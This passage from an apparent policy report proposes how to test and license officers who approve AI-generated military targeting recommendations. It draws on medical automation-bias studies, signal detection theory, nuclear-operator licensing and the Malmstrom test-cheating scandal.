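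Repeating an exercise with one factor changed can show more than a single run. The European Leadership Network wants governments to fund experimental wargames of this kind, and Lamparth and colleagues have published their briefing, roles and options, which others could adapt. Suppose an authority has 20 staffs play the worked exercise and gives ten of them, chosen at random, a one-page rule naming the person who can suspend the scores. Everything else stays the same. Someone who doesn't know which staffs had the rule then reads the decision logs, with any mention of the rule removed, and records which staffs kept the second check.

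If eight of the ten staffs with the rule kept the check and only three of the ten without it did, the result would suggest that the rule works, but a gap at least that large would occur about 7 percent of the time even if the rule made no difference. To be confident, the authority would need to test more staffs, and they would have to be new because the first 20 would already know about the update.

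## Measuring decisions with and without the AI, using methods from medicine

A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may suspend the software's scores, but it can't measure how many of the software's mistakes an approver would let through. Medicine has a well-developed method for measuring this. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, increasingly use software that marks suspicious areas, and researchers test whether they make better decisions with it than without it. Most of the method also works for targeting. The difficult part is establishing the correct answers, because no laboratory test can determine whether an attack was proportionate the way a biopsy can determine whether a lump was cancer.

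### The same people and the same cases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guide for companies whose software marks possible abnormalities in scans, recommends having several doctors judge a set of cases both with and without the software. In the most efficient version, every doctor judges every case both ways, so differences in the doctors' skill or the cases' difficulty can't distort the comparison.

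The order of testing can still distort the comparison. If everyone works without the software first, practice alone may make them look better with it. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* (2026), a study of heart scans, dealt with this by splitting both the doctors and the cases into two groups.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
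| Group 1 | Set A with AI, set B without | Set A without AI, set B with |
| Group 2 | Set A without AI, set B with | Set A with AI, set B without |

Six doctors each read 119 scans twice, for a total of 1,428 readings. An approver who judged 119 cases twice, at two minutes per judgment, would need about eight hours.

The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that people forget the cases. Approvers may need longer, because a bridge beside a hospital is easier to remember than one scan among hundreds.

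In a headquarters, Maven supplies the map and the target files as well as the recommendations, so a test "without the AI" that switched everything off would mostly measure the value of the map. A fairer comparison removes only the recommendation, the ranking and the confidence score, and keeps the images, the reports and the time limit.

The realistic alternative to software is often another person, and FDA accepts two doctors reading the same scan as a comparison. A headquarters could likewise add a test condition in which a human analyst makes the recommendations. People don't always defer more to a machine than to another person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), when the first opinion on a scan was wrong, the odds that a second reader would reach the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather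 than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8 percent against 85.0 percent with a human, because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting chosen for it.

The FDA advises against filling a test with cases that the software gets wrong, because this would distort the measured benefit of using it. Researchers who study automation bias include many such cases because they need errors to study. An authority should therefore prepare two sets of cases. It can use a representative set to measure whether approvers and software do better together than either does alone, and a set with many planted errors to measure how many errors approvers miss.

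### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

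| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Approximate total over 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Since 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 percent. Only the most experienced group did better, and only slightly.

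The size of the fall is harder to interpret than its direction. The radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided, and the right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, so some of those shown with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures don't carry over directly to practice. Still, the AI was wrong in nearly a third of cases, which should have made the radiologists more suspicious, if anything.

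A newer British experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), does include an unaided round. Ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, judged the same cases with a commercial AI. The researchers had chosen many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71 percent alone to 39 percent with the AI. An approver makes the same kind of error, an omission error, by overlooking a family that the software left unmarked.

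The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. The readers correctly cleared 21 percent of those healthy cases alone and 39 percent with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose scan six of the ten readers wrongly marked when working alone. Only two marked it when they had the AI, which also marked it but gave suspicion scores of only 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

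However, all ten readers did the unaided round first. If they had become less willing to call anything cancer by the second round, they would also have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. That probably doesn't explain a 32-point fall, but varying the order would have helped rule it out. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience working with AI.

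In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), experience gave more protection. Nine radiologists looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, half of which contained a false finding by the AI. Inexperienced readers confidently judged 63 percent of the falsely flagged spots to be normal when they worked without the AI, but only 23 percent when they worked with it. The very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. The study had only three readers at each level of experience, so it doesn't contradict Dratsch and colleagues. It suggests that an authority should test both senior and junior approvers, and not assume that either group is safe.

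General training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice was free of errors scored 84.9 percent for their reasoning, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. Because only half the cases contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large as the average over all six. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without the course, so it can't show whether the training helped.

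### How a score of 91 percent can hide the errors

Suppose an approver reviews 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right. The approver follows 174 of the right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. That makes 182 correct decisions, or 91 percent, one percentage point better than the software alone, even though the approver followed 60 percent of the software's wrong recommendations.

A second approver can get the same score in a very different way.

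| | First approver | Second approver |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 180 | 174 | 166 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 182 (91%) | 182 (91%) |
| Software's errors that got through | 60% | 20% |

If every recommendation is to strike, the first approver authorises 12 wrongful attacks and misses 6 lawful targets, while the second authorises 4 and misses 14. Both get the same overall score because it counts the two kinds of mistake equally. The score also gives little weight to the cases where the software is wrong, which are where the approver matters most, because they make up only a tenth of all cases.

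In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 American doctors judged 750 images with and without an AI that looks for abnormalities. The doctors recognised 54.2 percent of abnormal findings without the AI and 88.5 percent with it. With the AI, they also cleared more of the normal images and took 23 seconds per image instead of 40. But they followed the AI 70 percent of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76 percent of the time when it raised a false alarm.

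Morisset and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the software, describe the remaining corrections as a sign of synergy. That seems generous, because the AI was right in about 88 percent of cases and the doctors who used it were right about 88 percent of the time on both abnormal and normal images. They seem to have added little to its answers. The AI clearly helped these doctors, and a hospital might reasonably buy it, but the study is discouraging about whether a doctor would catch the AI's mistakes.

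A report on approvers should therefore give the same two figures that a pass mark uses, errors caught and good recommendations rejected, and compare each with how the same people did without the AI. Kahn and colleagues similarly sorted the West Point cadets' decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the cadet followed it.

### Telling targets apart and being willing to approve

Approval rates for valid and invalid targets can be hard to interpret, even together. If one approver accepts 90 percent of valid targets and 20 percent of invalid ones, and another accepts 80 percent and 10 percent, the second approves invalid targets at half the rate but may be no better at telling them from valid ones.

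Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates the two abilities. It assumes that an approver forms an impression of how strong the evidence for a target is and approves if that impression exceeds a threshold. The evidence usually looks stronger for valid targets than for invalid ones, but the two groups overlap. *Discrimination*, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' averages. The *criterion* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

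Let *H* be the share of valid targets that the approver accepts and *F* the share of invalid ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

For the first approver, *d*′ is 1.28 − (−0.84), or 2.12. For the second it is 0.84 − (−1.28), which is also 2.12. Their criteria are −0.22 and +0.22. A negative criterion means that a person leans towards approving, and a positive one means they lean towards refusing. (Some papers leave the minus sign out of the criterion's formula, which reverses the meaning.) The two approvers are equally good at telling targets from non-targets, and differ only in that the second is more cautious.

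The authority may still want more caution. Given 900 valid and 100 invalid targets, the first approver authorises 20 wrongful attacks and the second 10, but the second also turns down 90 more valid targets. The second approver is preferable if one wrongful attack is more than nine times as bad as one missed target. But the authority can get more caution by changing an order, without running a course. A course that improved judgement might produce someone who accepts 90 percent of valid targets and 10 percent of invalid ones, with a *d*′ of 2.56. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related point about software design, that two ways of presenting advice can produce the same accuracy but change how much evidence people demand.

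Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, give real figures for the same calculation. They took 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, and compared the decisions made in ordinary screening with those of their own radiologists. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| | Women with cancer called back | Healthy women called back | *d*′ | Criterion |
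|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61.2% | 1.6% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Study, without AI | 81.0% | 32.7% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Study, with AI | 74.9% | 14.0% | 1.75 | 0.20 |

With the AI, the study's radiologists found 23 fewer cancers, which sounds like automation bias and nothing else. But they also called back 71 fewer healthy women, and their discrimination improved. The AI made them better at telling the two groups apart and also less ready to suspect cancer. (They discriminated less well than the original screeners, probably because they had no earlier images or patient histories.)

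In the study behind the first two rows, half of the women had cancer, but nobody told the radiologists this. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed and unintentionally became quicker to suspect cancer. Approvers who meet a planted error every few minutes will probably also become more suspicious, even without feedback. Their rate of wrongful approvals is therefore likely to be lower in the test than on duty. Tests before and after a course can still show improvement if both have the same share of errors.

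Berger and colleagues use the same theory to measure whether people can tell right advice from wrong advice. Here *H* is the share of right recommendations followed, and *F* is the share of wrong recommendations followed. The approver who scored 91 percent has a *d*′ of 1.58 and a criterion of −1.04, which is a strong inclination to accept. This inclination can help when the software is more accurate than the person, because accepting more of its advice then raises the number of correct decisions, though it may also raise the number of wrongful attacks.

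The formulas fail when somebody makes no errors, because *z*(0) is infinite. Researchers commonly add half a case to the count and one to the total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). With this correction, an approver who accepts 18 of 20 valid targets and none of 20 invalid ones has a *d*′ of about 3.2. The same percentages on a test with 60 valid and 60 invalid targets give a *d*′ of about 3.6, so examiners should compare only people who took tests of the same length.

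Signal detection also leaves out how long a decision takes. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* discusses this limitation for laboratory shooting tasks. Two approvers with the same *d*′ are not equally useful to a missile battery if one needs ten seconds and the other needs two minutes.

### How many cases a claim needs

Catching all four planted errors in a simulator session proves very little, because a mediocre approver will sometimes do it by luck.

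To claim at the usual 95 percent level of confidence that an approver's true rate of wrongful approvals is below 5 percent, an authority needs at least 59 invalid test cases with no errors. If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance of no errors in *n* invalid cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at *n* = 59. Claiming a rate below 1 percent requires 299 cases without an error. In general, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*, where *p* is the rate to rule out.

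| Invalid cases, all refused | Highest rate of wrongful approvals still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Many tests fall far short of this. *Examining cognition in action*, a 2025 study of combat training, used a drill with 25 trials in which people should shoot and only 5 in which they should not. That may be enough to compare groups of people, but even a perfect score on five trials is very weak evidence about one person.

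Allowing one error raises the required numbers of cases to 93 and 473. The extra cases may be worthwhile, because a test that allows no errors fails many good approvers. An approver whose true error rate is 1 percent, well below the 5 percent limit, has about a 45 percent chance of making at least one error in 59 cases.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The invalid cases are a fair sample of those the approver will meet on duty. Fifty-nine mislabelled trucks support no claim about stale records.
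- The cases are independent. Ten files that all contain the same mistyped coordinates count as roughly one case.
- The approver's error rate stays the same throughout. Someone who tires after two hours has a different rate at the end.
- The approver behaves as on duty. Knowing that it's a test, or meeting many errors, makes people more careful.
- The examiners fix the number of cases in advance. If they stop as soon as the results look good, the confidence level is wrong.
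- The answer key is correct.
- The software doesn't change.

This rate is the share of *invalid* targets that the approver accepts. It differs from the share of approved attacks that are wrongful, which also depends on how many invalid targets reach the approver.

Pooling results from several people doesn't solve the problem of small samples. If ten approvers each refuse the same six invalid targets, that makes 60 correct refusals but only six different cases. The pooled result also describes the group, so one of the ten could still be much worse than the rest.

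If the software is wrong once in ten recommendations, a test with 59 wrong recommendations also needs 531 right ones. At two minutes each, that test takes almost 20 hours, and one with 299 wrong recommendations takes about 100. An authority can spread the test over many months, raise the share of errors and accept that people will be more suspicious than usual, or make a weaker claim. Most authorities will probably have to make a weaker claim about each individual and a stronger one about the whole group.

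Real cases with known answers will be scarce, so examiners will want to reuse them. The FDA recommends a small fixed limit on how often a case is used, a record of everyone who has seen it, and new readers for each study. Approvers talk to one another, so a memorable case may be useless after the first class has seen it.

### Who decides the right answer

Medical studies often take the correct answer from later events. Taib and colleagues used laboratory results or three years of follow-up, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a cancer registry. When no such evidence exists, researchers ask experts. In the study by Morisset and colleagues, three specialists judged each ultrasound image, and the majority view became the correct answer. The FDA says that the people who set the answers should not also take the test, and that a study should explain how it handles disagreement among them.

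The ultrasound panel judged only what each image showed, without knowing the eventual diagnosis. Examiners should likewise base the correct answer to each targeting case on what the approver knew or could have found out at the time. Approving a strike on a building that turned out to be a barracks may still have been wrong if nobody had good evidence that it was one. An approver may also have acted properly even though the strike killed civilians whom no reasonable check would have revealed.

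Some questions have factual answers, such as whether a recent photograph shows a playground, but proportionality requires judgment. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. It gives no formula for weighing one against the other, so two competent lawyers can disagree about a case without either being wrong.

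Examiners can have a panel of, say, five experts judge each case separately, in writing, without seeing the software's recommendation. If at least four experts agree, examiners can mark an approver's decision right or wrong. If the panel splits three to two, examiners should keep the case but mark only the approver's reasoning. Dropping every disputed case would leave an easy test, and approvers need practice with hard cases.

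Examiners should also measure how much the experts agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two experts each approve 80 of 100 cases and reach the same decision on 80 of the 100. Two people who each approved 80 percent at random would agree on 68 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this with the formula (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*). Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. With agreement that weak, the panel needs clearer criteria before anyone's licence depends on its answers.

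High agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right, since five officers from the same school may share a blind spot. A panel should include people from outside the command, with at least one specialist in civilian harm. Errors in the answer key also limit what a test can show. If 2 percent of 299 cases the panel marked invalid are actually valid, a perfect approver would appear to make about six wrongful approvals.

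The ChatGPT trial in Pakistan offers a model for marking reasons. Three doctors, who did not know which group a participant belonged to, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. For an approver, the markers could check five things:

- what military advantage the approver expected, and why
- which estimate of civilian harm they used, and how old its evidence was
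- what evidence they found against the attack
- whether they considered another time, weapon or target
- what new information would have changed the decision

Markers should score the reasons before they learn the decision, because they will otherwise tend to rate the reasons more highly when they like the decision. The two scores should also stay separate, so that fluent writing doesn't make up for approving a strike on a hospital and a refusal that was right by luck doesn't earn marks for reasoning.

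Reasoning scores can be used to test an aid as well as a person. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT that contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. Some doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of each answer. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because the traffic light pointed to suspect answers, the trial is stronger evidence for the value of a second warning system than for any improvement in the doctors' own scepticism.

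### Recording how approvers reach a decision

An approver can be right without checking anything, because the software is usually right. Two people may approve the same valid target, one after opening the original photograph and the other after reading only the label. They get the same score, but only the one who opened the photograph could have noticed if the label was wrong.

The software can record most of what examiners need:

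- which sources the approver opened, and whether this was before or after the decision
- whether they looked at the date of the newest image
- how long they spent on each file
- whom they asked for more information
- what they decided at first, what the software advised and what they finally decided

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026), a review, recommends keeping all three decisions in the last item and counting changes from correct to incorrect as well as useful corrections. But asking people for a first answer may make them more careful, so if approvers on duty see the recommendation immediately, at least part of the test should show it immediately too.

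Recording whether approvers check the evidence yields more data per session than counting the errors they catch. A session with 40 recommendations and four planted errors gives four chances to see whether an approver catches an error, but 40 chances to see whether they open the evidence. Records of checking also put an upper limit on how well an approver can be doing. If an error is visible only in the original image and the approver opens the image in 30 percent of files, they can't reliably catch more than about 30 percent of such errors.

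People can open a file without understanding it, as the students showed when they misremembered a gas reading in the spacecraft simulator. Eye-tracking cameras record more detail but don't necessarily make it clearer whether someone has understood what they looked at. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second on the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 when working alone. That difference is small compared with the fall in detection, and it would be hard to use for judging an individual.

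It is easier to ask people why they changed their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) did this with trainee radiologists. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. An instructor would want to respond differently to these two reasons, since a person who looks at the image again is using the advice well.

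Asking people how much they trust an AI can't replace recording what they do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted the AI's wrong recommendations less than its right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

Approvers who know that examiners count clicks will soon learn to open every image and close it without studying it. Examiners can discourage this by occasionally asking, after the decision, what an image showed and when it was taken.

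## Licensing and requalification, as nuclear operators do it

A test result describes one person using one version of the software on one day. Someone still has to decide whether that person may approve attacks, and for how long. Nuclear power plants have a similar problem with their control room operators, who supervise automatic systems that rarely fail. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with this problem by licensing the operators.

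### How a reactor operator earns a licence

The NRC licenses reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who direct them. Plants generally train both using what the regulations call a "systems approach to training". The plants analyse the job, derive learning objectives from it, teach and test those objectives, and revise the course based on how its graduates perform at work.

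The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (September 2021) describes a written examination and an operating test made up of a walk-through and a simulator test. Candidates must pass every part.

A candidate needs at least 80 percent to pass the written exam, and examiners don't round up. Senior candidates answer 25 extra questions and must also get at least 70 percent of those right, so good answers about equipment such as pumps can't make up for weak knowledge of the senior job. They have nine hours for the whole exam.

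In the walk-through, new candidates perform 15 tasks, some in the control room or simulator and others in the plant. For some tasks, the usual method won't work, and the candidate has to find the alternative in the plant's procedures. Candidates may consult manuals but have to know certain automatic actions and emergency steps by heart. If a candidate asks for a colleague to check a proposed action, the examiner may simply acknowledge it, whether or not it is correct.

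For the simulator test, candidates work as a crew through two or three scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes each, but examiners grade each candidate individually. If a candidate starts to make a mistake and a colleague corrects it, examiners grade the candidate as if the mistake had happened. If a candidate notices a colleague's error and doesn't correct it, examiners may mark the candidate as agreeing with it.

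The standards also explain how to define a critical task. "If pressure falls below 1,400 psi, start the pump" is not enough, because a candidate could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply. Examiners have to specify the pressure by which the candidate must have started the pump to avoid failing. Similarly, "stops the engagement if the aircraft is friendly" needs to specify the last second at which an order to stop would work.

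### Keeping the licence

*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets the conditions for keeping a licence. A licence covers one facility and lasts six years. It ends early if the holder stops working for the plant or no longer needs the licence.

Licence holders follow a continuous requalification programme in cycles of up to 24 months. They take an operating test every year, a written examination in each cycle and a medical examination every two years. If they fail a test, the NRC can require more training before they return to work.

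Nuclear operators must also do the job for at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the job.

Operators must know about changes to the plant's design and procedures, but the regulations don't require a new licensing examination for each change. That rule is reasonable for a plant that changes slowly but less suitable for targeting software.

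The evidence for this system is its long use, since nobody has run a trial comparing licensed crews with unlicensed ones. Reactor operators have written procedures for most emergencies and a simulator that behaves much like their plant, whereas an approver has to judge situations that no procedure settles. The approver's examination therefore needs more varied cases.

### Two people and a reliability check

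The U.S. Air Force (2020) uses a "two-person concept" for nuclear weapons, meant to prevent and detect a wrong or unauthorised act by somebody working alone. Both people must know the safety requirements of the task, be able to recognise an incorrect act promptly, and step in to stop it. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team.

The military also screens the people it trusts with nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), a certifying official judges each person's reliability before they start and continues to monitor it afterwards. Military members take a drug test every year, and everyone must report behaviour or circumstances that might affect their own or a colleague's reliability. The certifying official can suspend someone from nuclear duties immediately. Permanent removal needs a second official's approval,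 and neither step counts as a punishment.

Approvers could use a similar arrangement. An officer taking a sedative, for example, should be able to step aside for a week without damaging their career. But screening for reliability can't replace a test of skill, because a sober and conscientious officer may still approve a strike based on an outdated record.

### The cheating at Malmstrom

Launch crews for American nuclear missiles used to take three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90 percent. In 2014 the Air Force disclosed that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers by phone.

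Secretary of the Air Force Deborah Lee James and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson presented the findings on test cheating by missile launch officers in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Agents investigating drug use had found test material on officers' phones. Four officers were at the centre of the sharing, and there were signs of it from November 2011 to November 2013. Investigators substantiated 79 of the 88 cases they reviewed, at a base with roughly 200 launch officers. Twenty-eight of the 79 officers had sent and received answers, and five had known about the cheating without reporting it, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*. The Air Force removed nine leaders and the base's missile commander resigned, though none of them had taken part in the cheating.

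Wilson said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. They wanted perfect scores, because commanders treated anything less as a failing and sometimes used the scores as the only basis for promotion. A later retest supports his claim that they could pass without the answers. *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that 95.6 percent of 472 officers across the missile force passed, in line with past averages, though cheating may have raised some of those earlier results.

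Honest officers could hardly have met the demand for perfect scores. An officer who answers 95 percent of questions correctly on average will pass a 30-question test about 94 percent of the time, but will get a perfect score only 21 percent of the time. With three tests a month, the chance of a perfect score on all three is about 1 percent. Even for an officer who averages 99 percent, it is only 40 percent.

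The investigators also found that commanders pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short, according to their report, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

The pressure for perfect scores gave officers a reason to cheat, and the ring made it easy, but it is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the pressure. Wilson described it as a problem across the missile force, yet investigators found cheating only at Malmstrom, and he thought it probably wouldn't have happened without the four officers at the centre of the ring. Investigators may have missed cheating at the other bases, though, because they relied largely on asking people there, while the drug case had given them phone evidence from Malmstrom.

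Inspections and screening didn't expose the cheating either. In October 2013, while it was still going on, the base's commander praised his people for a "perfect score" in an inspection, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Launch officers were also subject to the reliability programme, which required them to report colleagues. James said that one person speaking up could have changed everything.

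Wilson announced that the written tests would become pass or fail and crews would move to a 17-month evaluation cycle like the one for aircrew. The cycle would combine open-book and closed-book tests with a simulator session and observation on duty.

An authority that tests approvers should likewise withhold exact scores from anyone who decides promotions. The candidate and the instructor need the details, but a promotion board needs to know only whether the licence is valid. Examiners also need fresh cases, because candidates can easily text each other answers such as "number 14 is a clinic". Practice sessions should stay separate from tests, so that people can show what they don't know while there is still time to teach them.

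### Certificates the military already has

The closest thing to an approver's licence is probably the certificate for joint terminal attack controllers (JTACs), who direct aircraft attacking near friendly troops and clear them to release weapons. NATO (2022) sets minimum requirements for certifying controllers and keeping them qualified, and also covers their instructors and evaluators. The U.S. Air Force's designated evaluators undergo recurring evaluations themselves. A Marine Corps controller needs a year as an instructor and at least a year of continuous experience in the job to become an evaluator, according to *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Evaluator*, a page on the unofficial careers site MOS Roadmap.

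Analysts who estimate collateral damage qualify much faster than nuclear operators. The August syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) sets out a five-day course of about 40 hours, including 18.5 hours of lectures, 12 of practical exercises and 3.5 of assessment. The assessment takes less than half the time the NRC allows a senior operator for the written exam alone. Analysts may use software, but US Central Command told Defense Daily that such tools need direct input from trained analysts. An approver, by contrast, receives a finished recommendation.

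The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Coordinate Mensuration Certification and Program Accreditation* (2009) covers another certificate, for people who measure the precise coordinates of targets.

These certificates are meant to show that someone can control an air strike, estimate harm or measure a position. Their stated purposes don't include catching a wrong AI recommendation, so a person could hold all three without ever having shown that skill. They are still good prerequisites for an approver's licence.

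### A model licence for approvers

The licence below is for a commander or staff officer who approves planned strikes. Its structure comes from the NRC, but the numbers are only a starting point.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | One system, one major software version and one kind of mission |
| Prerequisites | Current training in the law of armed conflict, a course on the system's known failures, 40 hours of supervised work, and fitness for duty |
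| Written test, every two years | 80 percent overall, and at least 70 percent on how the system fails |
| Simulator test, every year | 120 recommendations over four sessions, 20 of them wrong. The candidate must catch at least 16 of the 20 and reject no more than 10 of the 100 right ones |
| Oral test, every year | Explaining two hard cases, then five tasks on the system, such as tracing a label to its source |
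| Examiners | From outside the candidate's chain of command |
| Expiry | After two years, or on a change of post. Supervised work after three months away |

A battery crew would need a different simulator test, in which engagements go ahead unless somebody stops them. In their oral test, they should have to predict what the system will do after a given order.

At two minutes per recommendation, the simulator test takes four hours. A candidate who catches 90 percent of wrong recommendations in the long run has a 96 percent chance of catching at least 16 of 20, while one who catches 60 percent has a 5 percent chance. The test therefore separates good candidates from poor ones, but it is less reliable for those in between. A candidate who catches 80 percent has only a 63 percent chance of reaching 16. Proving that an individual makes very few wrongful approvals would take far more cases.

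Retakes weaken the standard, because the candidate who catches 60 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing on the first attempt but a 14 percent chance of passing within three. Two attempts seems a sensible limit, with more training between them and new cases on the second.

Some errors should fail a candidate whatever the total score:

- approving an attack on a site that the file shows to be protected
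- approving without the identification that the rules of engagement require
- approving an attack beyond the candidate's own authority
- letting an engagement continue after learning that the target is friendly, while there is still time to stop it
- falsifying a record of what they checked

As in the NRC's test, an error should count even if the lawyer or an analyst catches it before anyone fires.

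The list of errors that carry automatic failure has to stay short. Suppose it covers four of the 20 wrong recommendations. A candidate with a 10 percent chance of missing each one would fail 34 percent of the time on those four alone. A candidate with a 1 percent chance would fail 4 percent of the time. Examiners should therefore reserve automatic failure for errors that competent people almost never make and where the evidence is plain in the file. Otherwise they will recreate the demand for perfection that did so much harm at Malmstrom.

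### When the software changes

The Department of Defense requires software and equipment, as well as people, to be certified before anyone works with nuclear weapons. A targeting authority could similarly certify an approver and a software version as a pair.

Testers would run each new version on a fixed set of cases with known answers and compare the number and types of its mistakes with the old version's. If the old version made ten errors, all mislabelled trucks, and the new one makes six, all missed civilians, its error rate is lower, but the approvers haven't practised catching the errors it makes.

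A change to the colour of a button needs only a notice. If the display or the meaning of the confidence scores has changed but testers find the same kinds of error as before, approvers should have a briefing and a short practice set. A new model, a new type of sensor or a new kind of error should trigger the full simulator test. Until approvers pass it, they can keep working from the map and the original evidence with the recommendations switched off.

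With a major update every month, each approver would spend 48 hours a year on simulator tests. To reduce this, the authority could release major updates twice a year and allow only urgent repairs in between. That would delay improvements, and people will sometimes die because of the delay, so someone senior should be able to release an update early and accept the extra checking it requires.

### Standards, crews and examiners

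A licence should certify that candidates meet a minimum standard, not rank them. A test of this size can't show who is best, though commanders will want to know, especially for the hardest posts. If two candidates each catch 85 percent of errors in the long run, their scores on a test with 20 errors will differ by at least two about half the time. A promotion board that used these scores would be rewarding luck, and it would give candidates the same reason to cheat that the missile officers had.

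Choosing between licensing individuals and licensing crews is harder. A crew test shows whether doubts reach the person who decides, but it can hide a weak commander, and a crew licence would lapse whenever a member went on leave. The NRC licenses individuals, then grades both the individual and the crew at requalification. Approvers could be licensed the same way. A crew that failed would practise together more, and an individual who failed would have their licence suspended.

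Outside examiners are more independent than in-house ones, but they know less about the work and cost more. The NRC splits the job with the plants. Plants may write and grade the initial written examination and draft the operating test, within the NRC's standards. They also give most requalification tests, though the NRC approves their programmes and can give a test itself. In 1994 the NRC stopped requiring every operator to pass an NRC-run examination during each six-year licence.

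Outside examiners should probably give approvers their first test, when the authority knows least about them, and a random sample of their later tests. If local examiners pass 98 percent of candidates and outside examiners pass 80 percent of similar ones, the local tests have become too easy.

### Would a second approver help?

Under the two-person concept in nuclear work, the second person watches for an act that breaks a known procedure. A headquarters that required two signatures for every strike the software recommends might not get the same protection. An approver can accept a wrong recommendation while following the procedure perfectly, and a colleague looking at the same screen will see nothing irregular.

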